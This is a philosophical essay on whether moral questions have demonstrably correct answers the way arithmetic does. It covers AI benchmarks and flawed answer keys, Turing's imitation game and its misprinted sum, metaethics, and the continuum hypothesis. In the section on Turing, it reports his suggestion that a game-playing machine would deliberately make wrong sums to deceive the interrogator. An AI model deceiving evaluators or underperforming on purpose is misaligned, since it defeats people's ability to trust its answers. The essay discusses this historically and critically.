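# Arithmetic and moral judgment as tests of machines: do moral questions have demonstrably correct answers?

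## What a test with right answers needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence often compare machines with people by giving both the same questions and counting the correct answers. The method suits arithmetic, because anyone who can add can check a sum. Some researchers have also tried it on moral questions, such as whether a person may break a promise. To count correct answers, they must first know which answers are correct, and philosophers have long disputed whether moral questions have correct answers and, if they do, how anyone could find or prove them. These disputes belong to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true and how people could know them.

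Suppose we ask a person and a machine the same two questions. The first is to add 48,317 and 26,954, an exercise similar to one that the mathematician Alan Turing set an imagined machine in 1950. In the second, you have promised a dying friend that you will spend tonight at his bedside. On the way, you find a stranger with a broken leg on an empty road, and taking her to hospital would keep you away until morning. Should you break your promise and help her?

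The person gives the sum as 75,261 and the machine as 75,271. A referee can show that the machine did better by writing the sum out in columns. Seven and four make eleven, so the last digit is 1 and a 1 carries to the tens. One, five and the carried 1 make seven, but the person wrote 6 because he forgot to carry. Once he sees this, he will correct himself without needing to trust the referee or the machine.

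The person answers no to the question about the promise, and the machine answers yes. This time the referee has no columns to write out. She can report that most people agree with the machine, or that the machine gave a longer and more careful explanation, and the person can accept both reports and still think the machine is wrong. He may well have made a mistake, but the referee needs a different way to show it from the one she used to show the forgotten 1.

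### Benchmarks and answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare performers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), a philosopher and an AI researcher, similarly describe it as a dataset combined with a metric. The answer key is the list of answers counted as correct. Machine-learning papers call it "ground truth", which makes it sound more reliable than it is, because people write the key and can make mistakes. LaCroix and Luccioni cite research that found wrong labels on an average of 3.3 per cent of the items in some of the most widely used datasets, including ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures.

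A high score therefore shows that a performer's answers match the key, and it shows that they are correct only if the key is correct. Someone who suspects an error can look at the picture again in ImageNet or redo the addition in a table of sums. Checking a moral answer key also requires something independent of the key, but it is much less obvious what that would be.

A test that compares people with machines must also give both the same task. LaCroix and Luccioni give the example of medical X-rays. A doctor says that a disease is present or absent, while a diagnostic program may produce a degree of confidence. Someone must choose a threshold to turn that into a yes or a no, and the program's score depends on the threshold chosen. The promise question would raise a similar problem if the person had to tick a box while the machine could write a page of qualifications.

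They also argue that a moral benchmark would fail even if moral questions had correct answers, because no list of questions could cover every rare, high-stakes situation. This is a good reason not to infer from a high score that a machine will behave well wherever it is used. It is a weaker reason to reject comparisons on the listed questions themselves. No arithmetic test covers all sums either, but in arithmetic a single procedure, which includes carrying, works even for sums nobody has written down.

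### Four claims about right answers

People who say that a question has a right answer may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Existence: there is a correct answer.
2. Knowledge: someone can know what it is.
3. Demonstration: someone can show that it is correct to any competent person who doubts it, by steps that do not assume the disputed point.
4. Agreement: people accept it.

The sum meets all four requirements, or would after a minute spent adding the columns, so it is easy to treat them as one requirement. Other questions meet only some of them.

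A question can have a correct answer that no one can know. Julius Caesar spoke a definite number of words on the day before he died, but no surviving evidence would allow anyone to work out the total.

A person can also know something without being able to demonstrate it. A man who spent the night at home alone knows that he did not commit the burglary across town, but he may be unable to show this to a jury. Psychologists who study groups class jury decisions as tasks without a demonstrably correct answer. That describes the jury's position fairly, even though there is a fact about who broke into the house.

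A familiar puzzle has a demonstrable answer that people do not agree on. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, because the bat then costs £1.05 and the two prices add up to £1.10. Many people immediately answer 10 pence, but the demonstration would be just as sound if a large majority did.

People can agree on a false answer. Many expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, when it travels straight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, writes that people cannot make an act right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe that way. But some facts do depend on what people think. If everyone thought a diamond was worth more than $1,000, it would be, though no change of opinion could alter the carbon in it. Whether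 the rightness of an act depends on what people think, as the diamond's price does, is one of the main points on which metaethical positions differ. Disagreement has also played a part in the debate since antiquity, when Sextus Empiricus inferred from it that nothing is good or bad by nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021).

### What it takes to convince a doubter

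Demonstration matters most to the referee, and psychologists have analysed what it requires. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, report a distinction that Patrick Laughlin drew in 1980 between tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, such as algebra problems, and tasks in which a group can only try to reach a consensus. Later researchers have treated the difference as one of degree. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis set out the conditions for a demonstration. The members of the group must agree on a verbal or mathematical system and have enough information to reach the answer within it. At least one member must know the answer and have the ability, time and motivation to show it to the others, who must understand the system well enough to recognise a correct solution.

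So even arithmetic depends on some agreement. The person and the referee disagreed about the answer, but they could settle it because they agreed on how to add. Similarly, Laughlin (2011), in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, refers to solutions that are demonstrably correct within mathematical and other systems.

More information could change some people's minds about the promise question, but it wouldn't necessarily settle it. Two people could know how cold the night is, whether another car will pass and whether the friend would know that you had not come, and still disagree. They share no system for getting from the facts to a verdict, meaning a judgment that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required. The referee's task is easier when she and the person she is trying to convince share such a system. Suppose they both accept that a promise gives way whenever a life is in danger,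 and the stranger will in fact freeze before anyone else comes. She can then show him that he ought to help, but a third person who rejects the rule about promises has no reason to accept her argument.

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, stated the difficulty in general form: no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only describe what is the case. A deductive argument for a moral conclusion therefore needs a moral premise, which a doubter can refuse to grant. Geoff Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), observes that similar gaps exist outside ethics. No biological conclusion follows from premises that contain no biology, yet nobody infers that biologists cannot justify their claims. Hume's point thus leaves open whether people can have good evidence for moral beliefs.

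Whether a belief is justified can depend on which alternatives the evidence has to rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) gives the example of a father at a zoo who has adequate evidence that an animal is a zebra and not a lion or a horse, but may have none that it is not a mule with painted stripes. His belief is justified against the alternatives visitors normally consider, but not against a longer list that includes painted mules. Similarly, a father might be justified in believing that he should tell his children the truth and not lie to them, without having ruled out that he should keep quiet.

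The moral counterpart of the painted mule is nihilism, the view that nothing is morally wrong. A nihilist can also explain why people believe otherwise, for instance by saying that shared moral beliefs help groups cooperate whether or not the beliefs are true. Telling him that it is wrong to torture babies for fun will not persuade him, because he denies all claims of that sort. His explanation also predicts that nearly everyone will believe it, so he will not accept their agreement as evidence against him. Some philosophers answer that a person can be justified in a moral belief without first ruling out nihilism, since only relevant alternatives need to be ruled out. If they are right, they have defended moral knowledge, but without a demonstration that would persuade the nihilist.

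### Five positions in metaethics

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks of them. (Sayre-McCord uses the term more broadly, leaving open whether realism requires this independence.) Realists accept that some moral questions have correct answers, and most of them hope we can know those answers, but their position does not guarantee that we can. If moral facts are independent of human opinion, everyone could be mistaken about them.

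Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but they think all such claims fail to do so, much as an atheist thinks the claim that God loves you fails. They therefore deny that moral questions have correct answers that could be known or demonstrated. However, an error theorist can accept the sentence "breaking the promise is not wrong" if it merely denies that the act has the property of wrongness. In this thin sense, an answer key that marked every act "not wrong" would contain no errors, but it would be useless as advice.

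Expressivists hold that a moral claim expresses an attitude and does not describe anything. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Expressivists of Ayer's kind deny that moral questions have correct answers and that anyone can know such answers. Later expressivists, called quasi-realists, try to justify speaking of moral truth, and they can say "it is true that cruelty is wrong" to repeat that cruelty is wrong. An expressivist can show doubters that their attitudes conflict with one another or rest on a factual mistake, but not that they fail to match an independent moral fact.

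Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a person or group, so "stealing is wrong" might be true when one speaker says it and false when another does. They accept that moral questions have correct answers, and can accept that people know them, but only relative to a standpoint. On their view, an answer can be demonstrated to a doubter who shares the standpoint if its standards are clear. Relativists usually also think that people's attitudes or customs create the standards, although someone could consistently hold that different duties bind different groups as a matter of objective fact.

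Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitably defined point of view would support, such as that of fully rational agents or impartial spectators. On this view, moral questions have correct answers, and people can know them by working out what such agents would accept. A constructivist who wants to demonstrate an answer must defend both the reasoning and the choice of viewpoint, and constructivists disagree about which viewpoint is right.

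Surveys are needed to find out whether people agree about a given moral question, because none of the five positions settles it. An error theorist and a realist can both accept the results.

### What the positions imply for a moral test

Moral anti-realism, the denial of moral realism, does not imply that every answer to a moral question is as good as any other. A relativist can say that an answer misapplies the standards of the speaker's own society. An expressivist can prefer an answer that rests on accurate information and fits the speaker's other commitments. Even an error theorist can rank answers by how well they help people live together, provided the theorist does not call the best one true.

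Moral realism alone does not give a test maker answers to mark against, because a realist can consistently hold that some moral claims are objectively true and that nobody is ever justified in believing any of them. Intuitionists think that some moral truths are self-evident, or that people can perceive them directly, so a person could know that the promise is binding without having an argument for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the sceptics' objection with two friends, Thelma and Louise, who know that they hold opposite views about eating meat. If neither has an argument, it is hard to believe that both are justified. Even if Thelma does see the truth directly, she cannot demonstrate it to Louise.

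LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers who build ethics benchmarks tacitly assume moral realism, because without moral facts there would be no ground truth to score against. This seems too strong. A test of diamond prices can have a good answer key even though the prices depend on what people think, and a relativist could likewise write a key that records a named society's standards. LaCroix and Luccioni grant that there may be facts about social conventions, but reply that the researchers they criticise mean to measure whether a machine's decisions are in fact ethical. Their objection is strong against researchers who claim to measure that, but much weaker against those who state whose standards the key contains and claim only that the machine follows them.

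What to do about the stranger on the road is a question for an ethical theory, a general account of what makes acts right or wrong, rather than for a metaethical position. Consequentialist theories hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. Deontological theories hold that morality requires or forbids some acts whatever their results. A consequentialist would weigh the friend's distress and the damage to trust against the stranger's injury, while a deontologist would ask what the promise requires and whether a duty to rescue overrides it. They may well reach the same verdict for different reasons. A realist and an expressivist can both be consequentialists, so they could agree that you should drive the stranger to hospital and still disagree about whether that answer states a fact.

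## Turing's addition sum

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set his addition sum as part of a game. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed the game to replace it. In its first form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Turing called this the imitation game, and most people now call it the Turing test.

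Turing gave a few sample questions to show the range of subjects the interrogator could raise. The player is first asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, but declines and claims never to have been able to write poetry. The interrogator then tells the player to add 34957 to 70764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. Finally, the player is given an easy chess problem and finds the winning move after 15 seconds. Turing does not reveal whether this player is a person or a machine.

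### Why a machine might give a wrong answer

Arithmetic comes up twice more in the paper. Turing writes that a man who tried to pass for a machine would do badly, because his slowness and mistakes in arithmetic would give him away at once. Later he answers critics who claim that machines cannot make mistakes. They argue that an interrogator could unmask a machine by setting it sums, because of its "deadly accuracy". Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator.

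Turing assumes without argument that machines add better than people, and uses this to explain how a player could lose the imitation game by adding correctly. The game therefore doesn't measure how well a machine adds. It also doesn't measure how honest a machine is or how well it behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions the possibility of a machine that refuses, on moral grounds, to lie or pretend. The interrogator could identify it by asking whether it was a machine.

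Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing did not mean to encourage trickery, and that he expected human fallibility to emerge as a by-product of learning from experience. Turing offers support for this near the end of his 1950 paper, where he writes that processes a machine has learnt do not give completely certain results. But the paper also contains the passage about deliberate mistakes. Turing noticed the tension and told readers to reconcile the two passages, without explaining how.

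Turing also thought that the critics had confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine do something its designers did not intend. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition never break down. In that sense, machines cannot make mistakes. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine's output has a meaning and is false. A machine in perfect working order could make such an error by typing "0 = 1" repeatedly. A machine might also draw general conclusions from the cases it had observed, as scientists do, and it would sometimes get them wrong.

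An engineer can therefore establish that a machine worked as intended without finding out whether its answer is true. Anyone who suspects an error of conclusion in a sum can add up the numbers themselves. But philosophers disagree about whether a moral verdict can contain such an error, since expressivists like Ayer think that a sentence such as "breaking the promise is wrong" cannot be false.

### Checking the printed answer

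The answer 105621 is wrong. It stands in the original printing, in the philosophy journal *Mind*, and Turing does not comment on it. The columns give a different total:

| Column | Digits | Carried in | Total | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 + 4 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 7 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 3 + 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 | – |

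The correct sum is 105721. The printed answer has a 6 in the hundreds place instead of a 7, but its other digits are correct. Nine and seven make 16, so someone who forgot the 1 carried from the tens would write 6. Fokker, in *The Chess Example in Turing's Mind Paper is Really about Ambiguity*, identifies the same missing carry and remarks that a human calculator would be likely to make this kind of error.

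An old check called casting out nines also exposes the mistake, without adding the two numbers. Each number is reduced to a single digit by adding its digits, then adding the digits of the result, and so on. The digits of 34957 total 28, which reduces to 10 and then 1. The digits of 70764 total 24, which reduces to 6. Since 1 and 6 make 7, the correct sum must also reduce to 7. The digits of 105721 total 16, which reduces to 7, but those of 105621 total 15, which reduces to 6.

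The check works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of nine. For example, 700 is seven 99s plus 7. A number and the sum of its digits therefore leave the same remainder when divided by nine, and the remainders can be added just as the numbers are.

Casting out nines can show that an answer is wrong, but not that it is right. If someone swapped two digits and wrote 105271, the result would still reduce to 7. The check always catches a single dropped carry, because that error changes the total by 10, 100 or another power of ten, and no power of ten is a multiple of nine. Subtraction can confirm 105721, since taking away 70764 leaves 34957, the first number in the sum. Subtracting 70764 from the printed answer leaves 34857.

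According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the mistake is probably a hidden joke for alert readers, because a mathematician as good as Turing is unlikely to have left it in by accident. Fokker also treats it as a joke, but he reports a suggestion by Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that the imagined machine may add the way people do and have made an honest slip. These are guesses about what Turing intended. A reader can show that 105621 is wrong without knowing how it got into the paper, and regardless of Turing's standing as a mathematician.

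### Deriving 2 + 2 = 4

A stubborn doubter might accept every line of the table and ask why carrying should give the right total at all. Mathematicians can answer by going back to a definition of addition. The usual one goes back to the nineteenth century, when Richard Dedekind and Giuseppe Peano, among others, set out the foundations of arithmetic. It starts from 0 and the idea of the next whole number. If S(n) stands for the number after n, then 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(3). Two rules define addition for all whole numbers from 0 upwards:

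- a + 0 = a
- a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Under the first rule, adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged. Under the second, adding the number after b gives the number after a + b. Mathematicians call the definition recursive because the second rule reduces each addition to a smaller one, until only the addition of 0 is left. The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 runs as follows:

1. 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1), because 2 is the number after 1.
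2. 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1), by the second rule.
3. 2 + 1 = 2 + S(0) = S(2 + 0), because 1 is the number after 0, and by the second rule again.
4. 2 + 0 = 2, by the first rule.
5. So 2 + 1 = S(2) = 3, and 2 + 2 = S(3) = 4.

Turing's sum follows in the same way, although a person would have to apply the second rule 70,764 times. The column method is a shortcut, and mathematicians can prove that it always gives the same result. The proof uses the definition and the other standard axioms of arithmetic, which are the statements that the theory assumes without proof.

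The doubter can still reject one of the two rules. But someone who denies that a + 0 = a is using the plus sign for some other operation. His denial doesn't reveal a mistake in the proof, and everyone else can carry on adding. Denying a moral premise seems different. Someone who denies that a promise gives way when a life is in danger appears to understand the words "promise" and "ought", and to disagree with us about what people ought to do.

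The answer to an addition sum is also easy to demonstrate because no step calls for judgment. Turing explains digital computers by comparing them with a human computer, which in 1950 meant a person who did calculations for a living, following fixed rules with no authority to depart from them in any detail. Two clerks who follow the rules for addition will both finish, and if their totals differ, they can compare their work column by column from the right. At least one of them has made a slip in the first column where they differ, and they can find it by checking a few digits. They can also check a total by subtraction or by casting out nines. These methods use different steps, so the same slip is unlikely to go unnoticed in every check.

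### Correcting a mathematical answer key

Much of mathematics is harder to check than a sum, even leaving aside statements that the usual axioms neither prove nor disprove. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model may reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It scores one point if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise, however good its reasoning.

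The experts who wrote the problems had made many mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but promised a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. On 12 June it published a second version, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the original 350 problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, leaving 338.

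Scores rose on the corrected version while the ranking of the models stayed much the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account of Epoch AI's findings. On the hardest problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from about 35 per cent to 72.5 per cent. Those two figures come from different reports and may not be strictly comparable, but such a large change in one model's score suggests that the old key had marked many correct answers wrong. The old scores ranked the models fairly well but understated how many problems they could solve.

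According to Digital Applied, human reviewers had earlier estimated that about one in twenty problems was faulty. Some of the errors may have survived since the benchmark's launch in November 2024, so a demonstration may be possible long before anyone carries it out.

Still, the reviewers could check the key by working the problems again. A mathematician who doubts an answer can show its author the line where the solution fails, whether a person or a machine first raised the doubt. Reviewers could also correct some of a moral answer key by looking for misprints, false statements of fact and answers that contradict each other. But those checks would not settle whether you should leave your dying friend to help the stranger.

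### Right and wrong in the 1950 paper

Later writers contrasted arithmetic with moral judgment, but Turing does not do so in any of these passages. Some of his other remarks bear on moral questions, though he makes them while arguing about whether machines can think.

Turing writes that if the meaning of "machine" and "think" depended on how people commonly use the words, a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll would have to settle whether machines can think, and he calls this absurd. He may be too quick to dismiss surveys, since they are a reasonable way to find out how people use a word, though a much worse way to find out whether a particular machine does what the word describes. He later predicts that by the end of the twentieth century educated opinion will have changed so much that people can speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. He does not claim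 that this agreement would make machines think.

In the imitation game, the interrogator's guess has a correct answer, so the game does not depend on a poll in the same way. One of the players is the machine, whatever the interrogator believes. Turing could therefore predict that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. When later researchers adapted the game to moral questions, their judges could also be right or wrong about who had written an answer, but that did not settle whether the answer was morally right.

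Turing lists things that people say no machine will ever do, including telling right from wrong, being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He suspects that these people are generalising from the machines they have seen, most of which were ugly and built for a single narrow purpose. He discusses several items on the list separately, including strawberries and cream, but not telling right from wrong. His general reply is a good reason to doubt the claim that no machine could do this, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether one had succeeded.

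Turing comes closer to moral questions when he describes how a teacher might train a machine like a child. The machine would store statements, including orders, and would act automatically on any order it classed as well established. If the teacher says, "Do your homework now," the machine records that the teacher said so. It also stores the statement that everything the teacher says is true. It combines the two to derive the order to do its homework, and starts work. Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be causes no trouble here because the builder has supplied the missing premise, though a doubter would ask why anyone should accept it.

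Turing also considers an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they should do. He agrees that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. A driver may have one rule to stop at a red light and another to go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights appear together. He thinks this does not show whether people are machines, because rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, differ from laws of behaviour, the laws of nature that govern a person's body. One such law is that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Something can obey laws of behaviour completely without anyone being able to work them out. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next.

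A machine might therefore deal with moral questions even though nobody could write a complete set of rules for answering them. The lack of such rules is a bigger problem for a person who has to mark its answers. The two rules for addition cover every pair of whole numbers, but the driver's two rules contradict each other if a fault makes the lights show red and green together. Turing suggests that it may be safest to stop. This is sensible, but it depends on a concern for safety that neither rule mentions, and he adds that the decision may well lead to some further difficulty later.

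## The continuum hypothesis, a mathematical question the usual axioms leave open

Anyone can check Turing's addition sum, but no one has been able to prove an answer to some mathematical questions. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite collections that the German mathematician Georg Cantor tried and failed to prove in the late nineteenth century. Mathematicians now know that their usual axioms, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove it, and they disagree about whether it has an answer. Some philosophers infer that mathematics is no more secure than ethics.

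### Two sizes of infinity

A host can check whether a dining room has as many chairs as guests, without counting, by asking everyone to sit down. If every guest has a chair and no chair is empty, the numbers are equal. Cantor used the same test for infinite collections. Pairing each whole number 1, 2, 3 and so on with its double matches the whole numbers one to one with the even numbers 2, 4, 6 and so on. In this sense there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, although the even numbers seem to be only half of them.

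In 1874 Cantor showed that the real numbers do not pair off with the whole numbers. The real numbers correspond to all the points on an unbroken line, which mathematicians call the continuum, and they include numbers such as π that no fraction equals exactly. A later and simpler argument of his starts by supposing that someone has listed every real number between 0 and 1, beginning like this:

1. 0.3141…
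2. 0.5000…
3. 0.2758…

We can now build a new number one digit at a time. Its first digit depends on the first digit of the first number, its second digit on the second digit of the second number, and so on. Each new digit is 5, unless the digit it depends on is already 5, in which case it is 6. The new number begins 0.556. It differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it is missing from a list that was supposed to be complete. The same method works on any list, so there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

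Cantor wondered whether any infinite set of real numbers is too large to pair off with the whole numbers but too small to pair off with the full set of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no such set exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, the mathematician David Hilbert put it first on his list of open problems for the twentieth century, but neither he nor Cantor could solve it.

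### What Gödel and Cohen proved

Most mathematicians work from a standard list of axioms about sets called ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. In 1938 Kurt Gödel showed that nobody can refute the continuum hypothesis from these axioms. He started with any universe of sets in which the axioms hold and kept only the sets he could build in stages from explicit definitions. Both the axioms and the continuum hypothesis hold in this smaller universe. If the axioms implied that the hypothesis was false, it would be false in every universe where they hold.

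In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that nobody can prove the continuum hypothesis from these axioms either. His method, called forcing, adds new real numbers to a universe while keeping all the axioms true, and he could add enough of them to create a size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Joel David Hamkins compares forcing to the invention of complex numbers in *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011). No real number squares to −1, but mathematicians can add a number that does and calculate with the result. Writers often credit Cohen with the whole independence result, but Callard and Yourgrau question this in *Who Proved the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis?* (2026) because Gödel had already proved half of it.

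Both proofs assume that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so inconsistent axioms would both prove and refute the continuum hypothesis.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem had already shown in 1931 that some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. The theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a machine could list. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical statement, G, that is true exactly when G has no proof from the axioms. If G had a proof, one could also prove from the axioms that this proof exists, which contradicts G. Consistent axioms therefore cannot yield a proof of G, so G is true. Adding G as a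 new axiom only produces another unprovable statement of the same kind. Gödel also showed that such axioms cannot be used to prove their own consistency, which is why the results about the continuum hypothesis have to assume that the usual axioms are consistent.

The continuum hypothesis is a harder case than G. Anyone who believes the axioms are consistent has good reason to believe G, but the work of Gödel and Cohen gives no similar reason to accept or reject the continuum hypothesis.

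### One universe of sets or many

Gödel thought the hypothesis had a correct answer and that mathematicians needed better axioms to find it. In his view, ZFC incompletely describes a single true universe of sets. He proposed axioms asserting the existence of certain enormous infinite sets, called large cardinals. Over the next thirty years, set theorists used these axioms to settle many other questions that ZFC leaves open. But Azriel Levy, Robert Solovay and others showed that the standard large cardinal axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, which Gödel had chosen as his test case.

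The search for other axioms has produced candidates with opposite consequences for the hypothesis. *Mathematical and moral disagreement* (Jonas, 2019) reports that the set theorist Hugh Woodin once assembled a case against the hypothesis but has suspected since 2010 that it is true. He has been working on a conjecture that would make it true. Some of his colleagues prefer an axiom called Martin's maximum, which makes the hypothesis false because it allows more real numbers.

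Hamkins thinks they are looking for something that does not exist. In his view there are many universes of sets, all equally real, and the hypothesis is true in some and false in others. Set theorists can switch it between true and false by moving to a larger universe. He considers the question settled because set theorists already know in great detail where the hypothesis holds and where it fails. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) describes a formal theory of such universes in which the question likewise has no definitive answer.

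Hamkins also predicts that no new axiom will persuade everyone. Once mathematicians see that a principle settles the continuum hypothesis, he argues, it will stop seeming obvious to them, because they have worked in universes where it fails. His main example is an argument that Chris Freiling published in 1986. Freiling imagined throwing two darts at random at the line of real numbers. If the continuum hypothesis is true, mathematicians can arrange all the points in an order, other than left to right, in which each point has no more points before it than there are whole numbers. Those earlier points are a tiny share of the line, so wherever the first dart lands, the second will almost certainly hit a point that comes later in this order. But it should not matter which dart we call the first, so the first dart should also land later than the second. Since both cannot happen, the hypothesis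 seems to be false.

Most mathematicians were not convinced. They knew that some sets are too irregular to be consistently assigned a length or area, and they thought Freiling's reasoning about chance failed for such sets. This fits Hamkins's prediction, but one rejected argument is weak evidence about every future axiom. Someone who believes in a single universe can reply that an axiom may be true even if experienced mathematicians reject it.

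In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (2024), Hamkins argues that if mathematicians had made certain discoveries in a slightly different order, they would now regard the hypothesis as indispensable even for calculus. If he is right, what seems obvious in set theory depends partly on the subject's history. Many people suspect that moral beliefs depend on history in a similar way.

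### Clarke-Doane's comparison with ethics

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane compares the two subjects in his book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) and argues that mathematical beliefs have no better claim to knowledge than moral ones on grounds of disagreement, self-evidence or proof. He set out much of the argument in an earlier article, Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*.

Clarke-Doane begins with a remark by the philosopher James Rachels that mathematics has proofs and ethics does not. He replies that a proof shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms are. Ethics could have proofs too if we chose some moral statements as axioms, such as the rule that a promise gives way whenever a life is in danger, but a doubter could still reject the rule.

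Rachels could answer that mathematical axioms are self-evident and moral ones are not. But Clarke-Doane, following Bertrand Russell, points out that mathematicians are often surer of the theorems than of the axioms. His example is the axiom of replacement, under which, roughly, swapping every member of a set for some other object always produces another set. The axiom is not obvious, and it implies that there are extremely large infinities. Mathematicians find it plausible largely because they can use it to prove things they already believe. Moral philosophers often work similarly, adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together, a result they call reflective equilibrium. The reaction to Freiling's darts supports Clarke-Doane's description, since mathematicians gave up an appealing principle because of what it implied.

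Mathematicians also disagree about basic principles. Hermann Weyl rejected a principle on which calculus depends, that any collection of real numbers with an upper limit has a lowest upper limit. Edward Nelson denied that every whole number has a next one. Few people hold such views, but Clarke-Doane argues that few people have any serious opinion about which axioms are true, and that there is a great deal of disagreement among those who do. He thinks the proportion who disagree matters more than the total number. He adds that moral disagreements often reflect personal or religious interests, so they may be easier to explain away than disputes among mathematicians who have little to gain.

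He makes a good case that mathematical axioms are not obviously more secure than moral principles. That matters less for marking a test, because mathematicians who disagree about axioms seldom disagree about the answers to ordinary questions. Weyl and his opponents, for example, would have agreed on everyday arithmetic.

### Harman's challenge

Gilbert Harman drew a different contrast in 1977. He held that an observation is evidence for whatever best explains it, and that scientists use mathematics to explain their observations but never seem to need moral principles. When an astronomer predicts an eclipse and then sees it, her explanation uses a good deal of mathematics. Suppose a passer-by sees you lift the injured woman into your car and immediately thinks that you are doing the right thing. A psychologist could explain the thought by what he saw, his upbringing and how easily he feels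 sympathy. She would not need to assume that you really were doing the right thing, so the moral fact seems unnecessary to the explanation.

W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we have reason to believe in mathematical objects, such as numbers and functions, because our best scientific theories refer to them and we have reason to believe in whatever those theories refer to. In reply, Hartry Field pointed out that numbers don't cause anything. A function can help describe the moon's orbit, for example, but it doesn't make the moon move. Field tried to show that scientists could in principle do without numbers, and he worked out part of a version of Newton's theory that doesn't use them. Clarke-Doane adds that physicists demand evidence before they accept a new particle, but use a new function without asking for evidence that it exists. This suggests that experiments do not support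 belief in particles and functions in the same way.

Even if Quine and Putnam were right, their argument would cover only the mathematics scientists need. Physicists can probably manage without the axiom of replacement, and no prediction in physics appears to depend on the continuum hypothesis. Quine himself was willing to dismiss the highest levels of set theory. Harman's contrast is therefore stronger for ordinary arithmetic than for the axioms mathematicians dispute.

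Clarke-Doane accepts that moral claims do not seem to figure in our best scientific explanations. A moral realist can reply that moral beliefs do not need support from observations because people justify them by reflection, as mathematicians justify the axiom of replacement. But thoughtful people still disagree about many moral questions after reflecting on them, whereas a correctly predicted eclipse can impress even a sceptic.

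The philosopher Paul Horwich has since defended a version of Harman's contrast, arguing that ordinary mathematical beliefs are easier to justify than moral ones because they help explain the physical world. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that modern physics leaves no clear line between mathematical and physical things. That may be true of quantum mechanics, but it makes little difference to ordinary arithmetic, such as adding up two heaps of pebbles.

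### Companions in guilt

A companions-in-guilt argument defends a disputed belief by showing that the objection to it would also count against a belief the objector wants to keep. Putnam used mathematics in this way, complaining that philosophers accept arguments against moral realism while resisting almost identical arguments against mathematical realism.

The charge is usually about knowledge. Paul Benacerraf asked how people could know anything about the number 2, which has no effects and can't be seen or touched. J. L. Mackie raised a similar doubt about objective values. Field sharpened Benacerraf's challenge by arguing that we have a reason to give up our beliefs about such things if it seems impossible in principle to explain why those beliefs are reliable. Philosophers who argue from the evolution of moral beliefs raise a related doubt.

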